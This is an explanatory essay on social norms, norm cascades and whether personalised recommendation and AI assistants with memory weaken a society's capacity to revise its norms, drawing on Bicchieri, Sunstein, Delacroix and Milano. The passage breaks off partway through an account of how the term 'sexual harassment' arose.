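# Does Personalised AI Recommendation Weaken a Society's Capacity to Revise Its Social Norms?

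## Social norms, norm entrepreneurs and personalised recommendation

A social norm is a rule of behaviour that people follow because they believe that others follow it and expect them to follow it too. Examples include waiting one's turn in a queue and most rules about what to wear to a funeral. Societies sometimes revise these rules. In many countries, lighting a cigarette in company without asking went from unremarkable to rude within a generation. Personalised recommendation means that software chooses what each person sees, using a profile it has inferred from that person's past behaviour. It orders the posts in a social media feed, picks the next video and fills the front page of an online shop. AI assistants that remember their users tailor their replies in a similar way.

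Scholars disagree about how personalisation affects norm change. Some think that a norm gives way only when people encounter challenges to it and can see that others encounter them too, and that personalised feeds make both less likely. Others think that the same recommendation systems help scattered dissenters find one another and an audience. Both positions depend on an account of how norms persist and change.

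### What makes a rule a social norm

In *Diagnosing Norms*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2016) defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow on condition that they believe most of the people who matter to them follow it (an empirical expectation) and most of those people think one ought to follow it (a normative expectation). The people who matter make up a person's "reference network", and they need not live nearby. A rule can meet this definition even if nobody likes it.

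A queue for cinema tickets illustrates the definition. Bicchieri's students react with outrage when she describes a man who pays the first person in line to let him in ahead of everyone. When the psychologist Stanley Milgram sent his students to push into queues at ticket counters, people reacted very negatively in more than half of the cases, some with dirty looks and some with shoves.

A customer who goes to the back of the line is following a social norm if she does so because everyone else does and because she expects disapproving looks otherwise. If she always asks for an aisle seat because it suits her, that is a habit, and learning that other people now prefer the middle would give her no reason to change. If she waits her turn because she thinks pushing in is unfair, and would do so even in a crowd where everybody else shoved, she is acting on a private moral belief. A law against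 pushing in would differ from all three because a council would write it, officers would enforce it, and a later vote could repeal it from a set date.

Nobody can repeal a social norm as a legislature repeals a law. The philosopher Ryan Muldoon, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) summarises, argues that this makes norms a difficult form of regulation. Law can change some shared behaviour quickly. On 3 September 1967 Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Bicchieri remarks that the change went smoothly, presumably because nobody wanted to stay on the left once they expected everyone else to be on the right. But which side to drive on is a convention, which drivers have no temptation to break. Footbinding in China, the painful wrapping of girls' feet to keep them small, was a norm with a penalty, since families thought women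 with unbound feet less desirable as wives. Ye and Zino (2024), in *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms*, recount that the Manchu government began trying to abolish it in 1665, but at the start of the twentieth century the vast majority of women in the northern rural counties still had bound feet. People began to abandon the norm in the 1910s, and it was gone in about 30 years.

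People can follow the same practice for different reasons, so Bicchieri recommends asking them what they would do if most of their reference network acted otherwise. She imagines two groups that both marry off their daughters at puberty. They share the same ideas about honour and fertility, but only the first believes that its religion commands the practice. A campaign that changed what people expect of their neighbours would be far more likely to succeed in the second group.

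### How a norm can outlive its support

A norm rests on beliefs about other people, so it can survive even when those beliefs are false. In one study cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but on average they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases where most people privately reject a norm but wrongly think that others accept it.

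Bicchieri describes how a group gets into this state. People watch one another for clues about what is proper, but they can see only conduct, not opinion, and fear of being ridiculed or shunned keeps them from speaking frankly. Each person knows that she complies because of social pressure, but assumes that the others comply out of conviction. She concludes that she is the only doubter and keeps complying, which misleads the others in the same way.

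Surveys of female genital cutting suggest that a practice can be far more common than support for it. In Sudan in 2006, 89.3 per cent of women aged 15 to 49 had been cut and 23.7 per cent supported the practice; in Burkina Faso the figures were 72.5 and 11.1 per cent. In Chad, practice and support nearly matched. Bicchieri cautions that the figures do not establish pluralistic ignorance, because the surveys asked women for their own attitudes but not what they thought other women believed. The Sudanese figures also fit a population in which women know that others object but are forced to continue, or one in which the practice is so ordinary that nobody considers an alternative.

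Correcting people's false beliefs about one another may not be enough to change a norm. Campaigns that tell students how little their classmates actually drink can reduce drinking. Bicchieri's explanation is that heavy drinking on campus depends mostly on beliefs about what others do. Where people also fear disapproval, they will not change their behaviour until they believe both that what they are told about others' private opinions is accurate and that the others will change too.

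The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for showing in public a preference other than the one held in private. In *The Social Science Behind How Change Happens*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2019) describes seeing an older professor stroke a student's hair in a law school hallway in the late 1980s. When Sunstein told the student it was inappropriate, she said it was fine. Half an hour later she came to his door in tears, said that it happened all the time and begged him to tell no one.

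Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, built a model of the choice that such a person faces, with political revolution as its subject. Let *x* be someone's private view, from 0 (wholly for the existing order) to 1 (wholly for the opposition), and let *S* be the share of public support that she expects the opposition to have, with influential people counting for more. Siding with the existing order gives her

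*f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*),

and siding with the opposition gives her

*F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*).

The *f* and *F* terms stand for reputation, meaning the company, backing and standing that people get from being on a side, which grow with the side's size. The *N* terms stand for integrity, the comfort of saying what one thinks. As *S* rises, the first sum shrinks and the second grows, so people with milder and milder private objections have reason to speak. Neither sum includes the benefits of the new order, because one person's stance is too small to bring it about. A slight rise in *S* can therefore set off a bandwagon, and how far it goes depends on how many people are ready to join at each level of *S*.

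Kuran's evidence is that revolutions come as a surprise. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study concluded that the Shah's position was very secure, and in the spring of 1978 even Ayatollah Khomeini privately expected the Shah to put down the unrest. Hidden opposition explains this well, but the explanation is hard to test because private views come to light only after the collapse, when people have good reason to say they never supported the old order.

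### Norm entrepreneurs and norm cascades

Sunstein (1996), in *Social Norms and Social Roles*, extended this reasoning from regimes to norms. He argued that many norms are more fragile than they look because people comply without much allegiance to them. Norm entrepreneurs, his term for people who set out to change norms, can exploit that fragility. People who dislike a norm would each rather someone else took the risk of defying it. The entrepreneur overcomes this reluctance by signalling commitment in public, building a coalition and making defiance less risky for the next person. Sunstein's examples include an anti-smoking campaign among African-Americans, with posters in Harlem subways that showed a skeleton resembling the Marlboro man lighting a cigarette for a black child. Smoking among black teenagers fell steeply over a decade, while the rate among white teenagers barely changed.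 He suggests the campaign may be part of the reason, along with differing ideas of what was fashionable.

As the social penalties for defying a norm shrink, more people defy it. Past a tipping point, people who still follow the old norm attract disapproval instead. The rapid shift that results is a norm cascade, in which each person's change of behaviour prompts others to change.

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, place the cascade within a three-stage sequence based on the behaviour of states. In the first stage, emergence, norm entrepreneurs persuade a few leading adopters. They work from an organisation that gives them access to the press and decision-makers, and they often have to violate existing standards of behaviour, as the suffragettes did when they broke windows and chained themselves to fences. In the second, the cascade, others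 adopt the norm out of a wish for legitimacy, conformity or esteem. In the third, internalisation, people take the norm so much for granted that they stop discussing it.

Women's suffrage fits the pattern closely. Twenty states had given women the vote by 1930, eighty-two years after the Seneca Falls convention of 1848, and all of them did so under strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. About forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years, including countries that faced no domestic pressure.

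Finnemore and Sikkink concede that many new norms never reach a tipping point, and that nobody had a theory of why tipping happens where it does. Many of the same people ran the suffrage and temperance campaigns, but the temperance campaign failed. The pattern also applies only partly to individuals. Governments keep track of one another's laws, and treaties record who has signed, so a state can easily learn how many others have adopted a norm. A person who wonders whether her neighbours still believe in a norm has no such record, so she judges by what she happens to see and hear, much of which now reaches her through feeds.

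The suffrage case also complicates the idea that norms suppress opinions people already hold. Finnemore and Sikkink note that most women did not at first share the suffragists' view of their interests and had to be persuaded of it. Some norm change brings out existing objections, which depends mainly on people finding out that others share them. Other norm change creates new objections through persuasion, which depends on people encountering arguments they did not look for. Personalisation might affect these two processes quite differently.

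### Four steps in revising a norm

These accounts suggest a way to divide the process into parts that can be studied empirically. A society's capacity to revise its norms is its ability to complete four steps when its members have reason to change those norms.

1. Someone notices a problem. This is hardest with internalised norms, which give people little occasion to think about them. The rule that armies spare medical staff goes back to a Swiss banker, Henry Dunant, who came upon the battle of Solferino in 1859 and could not regard what he saw there as normal.
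2. The problem gets a shared name. Opponents of female genital mutilation made little headway, Finnemore and Sikkink report, while people called the practice "female circumcision".
3. People learn that others object. Pluralistic ignorance is a failure at this step.
4. Enough people move together. Bicchieri's example is a village without latrines. Every household may accept that open defecation spreads disease, but if only some of them build and use latrines, the water stays polluted and the effort is wasted.

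The steps can overlap, since a good name may be what makes people notice. But a recommender might affect them differently, speeding up the second by carrying a new phrase to everyone likely to care about it and slowing the fourth by leaving those people unsure who else has heard it. Evidence about one step therefore supports few conclusions about the others. Experiments need to test whether the last two steps depend on people knowing that others saw the same thing, though Bicchieri already attributes part of the mass media's influence to each viewer's awareness that many others are getting the same message.

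A society that can revise its norms can also make them worse. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that, by definition, no norm is bad from the standpoint of its promoters, and rules of racial superiority once had sincere promoters. Sunstein's list of recent cascades includes the attack on apartheid, the rise of feminism and the assault on affirmative action, and few readers would welcome all three. He also stresses that good norms help get people to vote and keep promises, and that a society can run into serious trouble when such norms dissolve.

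A society's capacity to change its norms should be assessed separately from the direction of the change. If an ugly norm spreads through a feed, that is not evidence that the feed has weakened this capacity; if anything, it suggests the opposite. A system that made all norms harder to change would protect good norms as well as bad ones, which some people might count in its favour.

### How a recommender chooses what each person sees

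*Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) uses "recommender" for any AI system that suggests items or content based on a person's preferences or requests. Librarians and friends have always made recommendations, but according to the paper, automated ones are more pervasive and persuasive, leave a record of every suggestion and choice, and are faster and more complex. Designs vary by company, but a typical feed works roughly as follows.

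The platform first records what a user clicks, how long she watches, what she likes, answers, skips or hides, and whom she follows. A model then uses these records to build a profile of her, which is often just a long list of numbers. People who behave alike get similar numbers, and the list need not contain any label such as "vegetarian". Inferring a person's traits or preferences automatically in this way is called profiling.

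A large platform holds too many posts to assess them all on each visit, so a fast, crude filter first picks out hundreds or thousands of candidates. These typically come from accounts the user follows and from posts that people with similar profiles have enjoyed. A slower model then estimates how likely the user is to like, reply to, finish watching or hide each candidate. The system multiplies each estimate by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the results for each candidate and sorts the candidates by their totals, a process known as engagement-based ranking.

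The weights can change which post a user sees first. Suppose a like counts 1 and a reply counts 10. A cooking video that a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking and a 1 per cent chance of replying to scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. A post attacking a local wedding custom, with a 4 per cent chance of a like and a 3 per cent chance of a reply, scores 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.34 and ranks first. If the company cuts the weight of a reply to 1, the video ranks first, by 0.11 to 0.07, although the user and the two posts are the same. The user's neighbour, whose profile produces different probabilities, may never see the wedding post under either setting.

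The company retrains its models on what she does next, and the cycle begins again. Pedreschi and colleagues call this the human-AI feedback loop. The system partly produces its own data, since nobody can click on a post they never saw, and this can distort the data. In a simulation of predictive policing that Pedreschi and colleagues describe, software sent officers to the districts with the most recorded crime, the officers found more crime there, and the records drifted away from the historical pattern. Outside researchers find the loop hard to study in recommenders because they usually have data on what users chose but not on what the system had shown them, and they do not know how often platforms retrain their models.

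### How an assistant with memory differs

Pedreschi and colleagues count conversational assistants as recommenders, but the differences between assistants and feeds matter a great deal for social norms. A feed selects from what other people have made, whereas an assistant writes a new answer for the person who asked, who may be its only reader. If the assistant has a memory, the software stores notes from earlier conversations, perhaps on the user's job, family or faith, and adds them to the text the model uses to produce its next reply.

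A woman wondering whether she may skip her cousin's wedding might see strangers on a feed arguing about it, with like counts beside each side. A ranking formula would have chosen them for her, so they would be a skewed sample of opinion, but they would be real people approving and disapproving in public. The assistant gives her one reply, possibly shaped by what it has stored about her family, with no comments underneath. A norm rests on beliefs about what other people do and what they expect, and anything she learns from the assistant about either is second-hand.

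## The argument that personalisation removes the friction behind norm change

The legal philosopher Sylvie Delacroix argues that personalised recommendation deprives people of friction, and that this will make it harder for societies to change. Friction here means encounters that unsettle a person's habits or views and prompt them to reconsider. Few are as dramatic as Henry Dunant's on a battlefield, but a stay with another family can be enough to make an ordinary rule at home look odd. If Delacroix is right, the damage is mainly to the first step in revising a norm, when someone notices a problem.

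Delacroix's argument starts from her view, in *Habitual Ethics?* (2022), that people do most of what they do well without deliberating, so behaving ethically does not mean rising above one's habits. *Challenging the algorithms that harm us*, a University of Birmingham summary of her research, gives the example of a firefighter who senses the right moment to enter a burning building. Such habits, including habits of noticing who needs help, serve people well as long as they stay flexible. If nothing tests them, they become rigid, and people stop noticing when a situation calls for something new.

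### How a feed could stop people from reconsidering

To change how they or their communities live, people have to picture an alternative, and they build that picture from what they have come across. Delacroix argues that as recommenders get better at fitting what people see to their profiles, varied chance encounters give way to an ever narrower set of experiences. Someone who lets an algorithm pick her dates, for instance, will probably meet fewer people whose lives make her doubt her own plans. Delacroix borrows from the philosopher Amia Srinivasan the idea of a "shadow me", who believes the opposite of much of what one believes. Meeting such a person causes anxiety, but it can also make clear that one inherited one's commitments and might have had others. Wilhelm von Humboldt similarly held that people develop their powers only if they have both freedom and "a variety of situations", and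 he feared that an interfering government would make its citizens alike.

Narrow surroundings would do less harm if people could alter them. Someone who joins a choir changes it while it changes her, and nobody knows in advance how. Delacroix thinks platforms and recommenders break this exchange because they adjust a person's surroundings unilaterally, based on her machine-readable past. The person can't predict how the system will classify her or how the classification will affect what she sees. Explanations might solve both problems, but a user who knew exactly why a post had appeared would still have no say in how the system chooses posts.

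People also need to try out a view before they settle on it. Delacroix argues that doubt improves a person's moral perception only if she can then "toy" with several stances and gradually find out which of them she can live with. Suppose a woman who has always accepted her community's wedding customs spends an evening, out of curiosity, watching videos by people who reject them. The system records a preference, fills the next day's feed with similar videos and suggests accounts of people who share the view, as if rejecting the customs were already a settled part of her identity.

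Delacroix calls this condition alienation, in a sense she takes from the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi. Jaeggi's *Alienation* (2014) locates the trouble in "the halting of experimentation". Relationships and roles always settle to some degree, which is harmless in itself, but a job or a marriage becomes alienating when the person in it can no longer treat it as something she might do differently. She may not notice, because the question of how to act has stopped coming up. With gender roles, for example, others mistake a pattern of behaviour for a quality of the person, and she loses the possibility of being something else. Alienation in this sense does not require loneliness, so a user with a lively feed and many like-minded friends may still be alienated.

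Delacroix grants that ordinary socialisation also fixes people in roles. Outside the feed, though, an event or an encounter can lead people to question those roles, much as demonstrations and civil disobedience reopen questions that the law had closed. People can then experiment a little at a time. She thinks personalised environments take away this gradual learning.

### The burglar alarm

Delacroix tests the idea on an invented case, told in the first person. After one of the narrator's social media contacts is burgled, her feed begins to favour crime reports, show her adverts for alarms when her online activity shows signs of anxiety, promote right-leaning videos and suggest new contacts with similar worries. She comes to greatly overestimate the risk and buys an alarm. Three months later, an email offers her a full refund because a watchdog has found the adverts overly manipulative. By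 then she has befriended other safety-conscious mothers, joined the neighbourhood watch and started campaigning for tighter border controls and random identity checks in the street. She dismisses left-leaning news and old acquaintances' invitations. She keeps the alarm and stands by everything that followed from buying it.

Delacroix first considers whether manipulation explains what has gone wrong. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as covertly exploiting a person's traits or weaknesses to steer her decisions, and the adverts plainly did that. But some philosophers hold that a person's later approval can make such an influence acceptable. John Christman would ask whether she would feel estranged from the new trait if she reflected on how she acquired it. She already knows how, and she does not mind. On this analysis, the platform's only wrong was one dubious sale,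 which the refund puts right.

Delacroix thinks that this verdict misses most of the harm. Christman's test suits a single, well-defined influence, because enough of the person is unaffected by it to judge it. Here the feed has shaped her politics, her friendships and her sense of what is normal, so the judgment that approves of the change is partly a product of the feed. She can be alienated in Jaeggi's sense without regretting anything and without anyone having meant her harm. Delacroix also worries about software that sets personalised homework, whose makers may have admirable aims, so a charge of manipulation would fit them badly.

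The case supports Delacroix's conclusion less well than she suggests. It is meant to show a woman losing the capacity to change, yet in three months she has changed her politics, her friends and how she spends her time. Delacroix stipulates, without argument, that the woman will now find it harder to change again, and her conclusion depends on this. Nor does one person's closed mind make a society less able to revise its norms. A campaigner for identity checks is trying to change what her neighbours accept, and the suffragettes succeeded without being open-minded about whether women should vote.

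### Tension, judgment and the "normative muscle"

Delacroix had worked out some of the psychology earlier with Michael Veale, a researcher in technology policy. In *Smart Technologies and Our Sense of Self* (2019), they argue that people grow partly through tensions between what they feel and what they want to be. A parent who is getting angry may also want to be patient, and she learns something from that conflict. Suppose a system detects the first signs of anger in her face or voice and changes her surroundings to remove the cause. The household would probably be calmer, at least for a while, but she would have lost a chance to learn about herself. Companies had already considered similar products. An Amazon patent from 2018 includes a drawing of a voice assistant that detects that a woman is ill or upset and offers her a recipe for chicken soup, although firms patent many things they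 never build.

Part of this worry comes from the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, whose *Smart Technologies and the End(s) of Law* (2015) is about machines that "read" people. In conversation, people know roughly how the other person will take a remark and adjust to that, but they can't do this with a profiling system because they can't tell what it will infer. Hildebrandt fears that such systems may detect and steer people's emotions before they have formed their own response to those emotions, and that people will then become as machine-like as the technology assumes. She proposes counter-profiling, in which citizens and organisations gather data on the profilers. Delacroix and Veale doubt that better information would be enough, because people also need the habit of reflecting on it, and profiling may weaken that habit.

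Delacroix and Veale connect personalisation to social norms through "judgment", a term they take from the political philosopher Hannah Arendt for the capacity to question widely accepted practices when those practices are wanting. People exercise this capacity when something jars. In a perfectly personalised world nothing would jar, and people might stop questioning anything. Delacroix and Veale present this as the limiting case, but they draw a severe conclusion from it, that profiling may in the long run amount to "social cruelty", a category in which the philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni includes slavery, torture and genocide. They reason that profiling, like slave-owning, does not depend on the person's own view of who she is. No recommender has nearly as much control as a slave-owner, if only because its users can leave.

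Delacroix (2018), in *From agency-enhancement intentions to profile-based optimisation tools*, asks whether people who leave moral decisions to software are taking "normative holidays", and whether their "normative muscle" would weaken from disuse if the holidays never ended. She called the essay a provocation and offered no measurements. In *Habitual Ethics?* she applies the same image to law, which also relieves people of deciding things for themselves, and quotes Alexis de Tocqueville's fear that government would reduce a nation to a flock of timid animals. This makes the image a weaker argument against recommenders in particular, because women won the vote, and smoking in company became rude, in countries with extensive laws. Experiments could test whether moral judgement weakens in this way, and those on flattering AI assistants come closest.

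### Why calls for moral change are easy to filter out

Friction is unpleasant, so a company that tunes its software to please people has a reason to remove it. This may affect moral criticism more than most content. In *Why Moral Progress is Annoying*, the philosophers Westra and Kelly (2024) describe someone who is eating a bacon sandwich when a person at the table starts talking about being a vegan. The diner cares about animals and would step in if a neighbour mistreated a dog, but still rolls their eyes. Westra and Kelly use the term "eyeroll heuristic" for people's assumption that they may ignore a moral complaint if it is preachy and annoying.

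Westra and Kelly argue that human minds contain a set of mechanisms, a "norm psychology", which keeps behaviour in step with local rules. When it works well, people hardly notice the rules. A traveller in an unfamiliar country notices them constantly, and ends the day worn out from ordering meals and taking the underground. Changing norms at home can have the same effect, and Westra and Kelly call the resulting discomfort affective friction. It arises whether the new norm is better or worse than the old one, so it is not evidence for or against the norm. In 1975 the *New York Times* reported that employers told women who complained of sexual harassment at work that they were prudish and could not take a joke.

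Westra and Kelly do not discuss recommenders, but their account suggests a problem with them. Feeds learn from what people hide, and a person's first response to a sound moral criticism may well be to hide it. In the earlier example, a post attacking a local wedding custom scored 0.34 and a cooking video scored 0.20. If the company now counts a hide as −10, and the user has a 5 per cent chance of hiding the post and no chance of hiding the video, the post's score falls to 0.34 − 0.50 = −0.16. The post then ranks below the video, although nobody at the company has decided to protect the wedding custom. A formula that rewards angry replies can instead push irritating posts up.

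More friction is not always better. Westra and Kelly warn that when people who have adopted a new norm correct or mock those who have not, the second group may band together and deliberately break the norm as openly as they can. Delacroix (2025), in *Designing with Uncertainty*, cites an experiment by Bail and colleagues in which exposure to opposing political views increased polarisation, particularly among conservatives. Westra and Kelly suggest ways of easing the discomfort, such as appealing to curiosity, praising people who follow the new norm and presenting it in a way that suits the listener's identity. A recommender could in principle do the last of these rather well.

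They also accept that irritation sometimes protects a society from bad norms, as an immune system protects a body, though it also keeps out a few good ones. But norm psychology reacts to unfamiliarity rather than harm, and people can use moral arguments to tell the two apart. A feed that hid whatever annoyed its users would also react to unfamiliarity rather than harm, and would give them fewer arguments to consider.

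### How far the argument holds

Delacroix raises an objection to her own argument. Every habitat narrows what people meet and shapes how they think, and people need some of that narrowing. She cites the philosopher Clare Carlisle's point that a person open to change without limit would have no character of her own. If feeds have become a kind of habitat, it seems odd to blame them for having the same effects. Delacroix replies that people normally help to build their habitats, whereas platforms and recommenders allow them no constructive input.

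As a description of platforms, that is too strong, because users can follow, search, mute and hide, and the system responds. But these actions only influence which items the system selects. Users have no comparable influence over what it selects for, so a narrower version of her reply still holds. Her claim that a stance becomes "irretrievably associated" with a person's profile is less convincing. A profile that changes with every click may give too much weight to a passing interest, but that weight can fall just as fast.

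Comparison with life offline weakens the case further. If a young woman in a village wonders aloud whether she has to marry, her neighbours may bring it up for years, while online she can raise the question under an invented name. By 2025 Delacroix accepted that research had complicated the idea of the filter bubble, a narrowed range of content that personalisation produces, and that online media are often more ideologically diverse than offline media. She now stresses that platforms reward certainty and punish nuance, so that people may meet plenty of disagreement but in a form they cannot explore. This gives up much of the claim about narrowing but keeps the claim about trying out a stance. In *Habitual Ethics?* she had also acknowledged the power of social media to mobilise people, citing the videos of police brutality that Black Lives Matter spread. Those videos brought friction into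 the feeds of viewers who had trusted the police.

Willis (2026) argues in *Bridging the Divide* that chatbots can offer a low-risk space to test reasons and rehearse opposing arguments, and Delacroix thinks specially designed ones could help people develop half-formed moral views. An assistant with a memory might work badly for this, because it could store a rehearsed argument as a fact about the user.

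Another doubt is how much moral change depends on habit. *Comment on Sylvie Delacroix Habitual Ethics?* gives the example of Jim, who grew up in a very racist environment and later rejected racism. When he comes across a wounded woman from another ethnic group, his habitual impulse is to run away, but he makes a rational effort and helps her. Such moments are rare, but moral growth depends on them. If deliberate reasoning can generally overcome habit in this way, people with rigid habits can still revise a norm when they meet a good argument. Delacroix could answer that something must first have made Jim doubt what he grew up with, and that friction matters at this earlier stage.

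The argument's largest weakness is a lack of measurement. Delacroix sets her analysis apart from studies of the effects of echo chambers because her subject is people's capacity to transform themselves. But her claim that personalised environments reduce this capacity is still a claim about cause and effect. She notes that Humboldt assumed people need varied situations to develop, that this assumption is hard to verify because "development" is hard to define, and that psychological studies of monotony come closest to testing it. A direct test would randomly assign people to personalised or unpersonalised feeds for many months, then compare how readily they question a norm they used to accept. Delacroix has identified a way in which personalisation could hinder norm change, but without such results nobody can say how often or how strongly it does so.

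### Ensemble contestability

Delacroix and Veale find the usual ways of adding surprises to people's feeds an inadequate remedy, because engineers who add serendipity to a recommender still aim to satisfy the user, and they treat her preferences as hidden when those preferences are partly unformed. Software that predicts what might change her mind is still personalising. Delacroix proposes showing people what other systems would have chosen for them, so that they can argue about the difference. *Diachronic interpretability and machine learning systems* (2022) presents this proposal, which she calls ensemble contestability, as a way to keep people able to contest a system in five years' time as well as today.

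The name comes from a machine learning technique in which engineers train several models on different samples of the same data and merge their outputs by voting or averaging. Delacroix would keep the outputs separate so that users could see where they differ and which factors led to each one.

*Habitual Ethics?* illustrates the idea with twins, Aisha and Paul, who follow a remote school programme because of a medical condition. Software chooses each child's lessons based on a profile of that child. Aisha wants to know why her science lessons are much easier than Paul's, and Delacroix imagines four versions of what happens next.

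1. The course coordinator sends Aisha a link to a website that generates a simplified approximation of the algorithm. She does not know what to make of it, and it gives her no means of changing anything.
2. The coordinator tells her that she would probably have received harder material if her recent psychological tests had come out differently, because her profile suggests that she responds badly to very challenging tasks. This is easier to understand, but it may become a self-fulfilling prophecy.
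3. Aisha sees what other systems would recommend. One ignores psychological tests. Another comes in two versions, one trained on data from girls-only schools and the other on data from boys-only schools. The recommendations differ so much that she begins to doubt the case for easy lessons, and she may ask to switch systems for a while.
4. The programme regularly moves students from one system to another, tells them each time, and asks them to score and describe how challenged and motivated they felt. Parents and teachers give their views too. The responses feed back into the main system, and the wider community debates what education should aim at.

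Explanations alone do not change Aisha's situation. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, similarly criticise the field for concentrating largely on helping people change their own features to get the outcome they want. A choice of systems does more for Aisha, but Delacroix doubts that Aisha's questioning would last without a wider debate. Without one, Delacroix thinks, comparing systems would become like comparing sweets, and pupils would tire of having an opinion. Delacroix therefore prefers the version with regular switching and public discussion. That version also gives Aisha the best chance of finding out whether other girls have received the same easy lessons, and so of turning a private doubt into a shared complaint. Much would depend on who picks the alternative systems, since a company could choose rivals that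 differ little from its own.

The school is imaginary, and there appears to be no published trial of the full design, but some of its parts resemble existing tools. Conati, Porayska-Pomsta and Mavrikis (2018), in *AI in Education needs interpretable machine learning*, discuss open learner models, which make a tutoring program's model of a learner's knowledge and emotions visible. This is roughly what Aisha gets when the coordinator explains her profile. Delacroix and Veale describe Balancer, a browser extension that displayed a stick figure whose load tipped to one side as the user's reading became politically one-sided. It seemed to make people's reading slightly more varied. Neither tool lets users compare rival systems, and *Navigating Model Multiplicity in Interactive AI Systems* points out that outputs from several models help users only if the interface presents them coherently and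 clearly.

For social media, Delacroix calls the idea quixotic. A school and its pupils both want the pupils to learn, but a platform that depends on attention has little reason to show its users a rival feed. The University of Birmingham summary suggests starting where less is at stake, for instance by showing Netflix viewers the titles that a different recommender would have highlighted. To shift the balance of power on social media, Delacroix would begin with data trusts, in which people pool their legal rights over their data and a trustee who owes them undivided loyalty negotiates with the companies. The first pilots date from 2022, according to the notes to her lecture *The Architecture of Moral Attention* (2025). She has since extended the ensemble idea to chatbots, with an interface that would present answers from several models trained on different data, but that too is still a proposal.

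## The argument that personalisation removes shared experience

A person can encounter plenty of friction without knowing whether anyone else has encountered the same thing. Sunstein has argued since his book *Republic.com* (2001) that shared experience matters for democracy. In *Democracy and the Internet* (2001), an essay making the same case, he argues that any system of communication in a diverse society should expose people to topics and opinions they did not choose in advance and give most citizens a range of common experiences. The first requirement resembles Delacroix's case for friction, but the second also depends on what other people encounter.

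One of Sunstein's examples of shared experience is the American evening news in the days of three television networks, when the lead story gave many millions of people something in common to think about. He lists three benefits. People enjoy a film or a big match more because others are watching it too, and strangers have something to talk about. People who would otherwise seem unfamiliar also come to regard one another as fellow citizens, which helps explain why news of a disaster brings in donations from far away. He reasons that common experiences must become rarer as channels multiply, and notes that more than half of the ten programmes most popular with African-Americans were among the ten least popular with whites.

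Those viewers chose their own programmes, and most of the services that worried Sunstein in 2001 also asked users what they wanted. One site let people build "a personal newscast" by picking topics such as weather and crime. By the updated edition of *#Republic* (2018), his concerns also included algorithms that choose for users, sometimes without their knowledge. A society with thousands of channels and no profiling would also have few shared experiences, so a decline in them is not by itself evidence against recommenders.

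### Why this is not a worry about polarisation

Sunstein also warns that like-minded people who talk only to one another grow more extreme, which he called the biggest issue in an interview that Harvard Law School republished in 2017. At the Carnegie Council, Sunstein (2017) described an experiment in two Colorado cities, left-leaning Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. He and his colleagues asked people for their private views on climate change, same-sex unions and affirmative action. Groups of five or six people from the same city then discussed the issues and tried to reach a verdict. When each person gave a private view again afterwards, people in both cities were more unified, more confident and more extreme.

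People can lack common experiences without being polarised. Two neighbours may both hold moderate opinions and read balanced reports, one about schools and the other about fishing quotas, and have no news in common to discuss. People can also split into hostile camps while watching the same televised trial. The distinction matters because polarisation can help to change norms. Sunstein grants that it probably fuelled the movements against slavery and for civil rights and sex equality, all of them extreme in their time. But campaigners who have grown fervent among themselves still need some experience in common with people outside the group in order to reach them.

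Sunstein writes in *#Republic* that his central claims are about ideals and are not empirical, and that most people's online browsing takes place on mainstream sites. He does not say that common experience has disappeared. In a published exchange with Fallows, a journalist who had written about the earlier book, he described the "Daily Me", an entirely personalised newspaper, as a thought experiment. He gives reasons to value common experience, but he is less precise about what people become unable to do when they lack it.

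### Epistemic fragmentation

In *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting*, Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021) point out that anyone who buys a printed newspaper can be certain that its other readers see the same adverts. People lose this certainty on the newspaper's website, where the adverts usually depend on data about each reader.

Advertising regulators have relied mainly on complaints, which mostly come from people who are not themselves at risk. A financial adviser might report a fraudulent tax service, for example, or a teacher might report a fashion advert that exploits worries about body image because she is concerned for her pupils. Once advertisers can aim such adverts only at people in financial trouble or at teenagers, the adviser and the teacher may never see them. Milano and colleagues define a "personal context" as the facts about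 a person together with the content that person sees. They call it "epistemic fragmentation" when people's personal contexts are hidden from one another, so that they cannot compare experiences.

Their example closest to social norms is a car advert that uses a sexist stereotype and reaches only people who agree with it. Few of them will complain, and the people who would object never learn about it. Bassan (2025), in *Algorithmic Personalization Features and Democratic Values*, makes a similar point about public debate, arguing that targeted messages do not reach the users who might object, correct or protest. A norm against such adverts depends on people disapproving of them, so it could lapse in one part of the population without the rest noticing. A new norm would be difficult to start for the same reason.

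Fragmentation does not require a filter bubble. Someone may see a wide variety of adverts and still not know what her neighbour sees, so adding variety to each person's feed would not reduce it. The advertising industry's usual remedy, telling users why they are seeing an advert, does not help much either, because a woman cannot learn from an explanation of her own adverts that men are getting better ones. Milano and colleagues support their case with examples rather than counts of complaints before and after targeting became common, so it remains unclear how much scrutiny has declined.

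### How women arrived at the term "sexual harassment"

Milano and Prunkl, in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, extend the idea from complaints to concepts. They borrow the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term "hermeneutical injustice", the wrong that people suffer when a gap in their society's shared concepts keeps them from making sense of their own experience. They divide the remedy into three stages: somebody forms the missing concept, the wider society takes it up, and individuals apply it to their own lives. Each stage depends on places where people can compare experiences.

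Fricker's example is Carmita Wood, an administrative assistant to a professor at Cornell University. The stress of fending off his sexual advances made her ill, and she resigned. *How Did Diverse Activists in the Second Wave of the Women's Movement* (Baker, 2005) recounts that Wood failed to get unemployment compensation and sought help from the women's section of a Cornell teaching programme.

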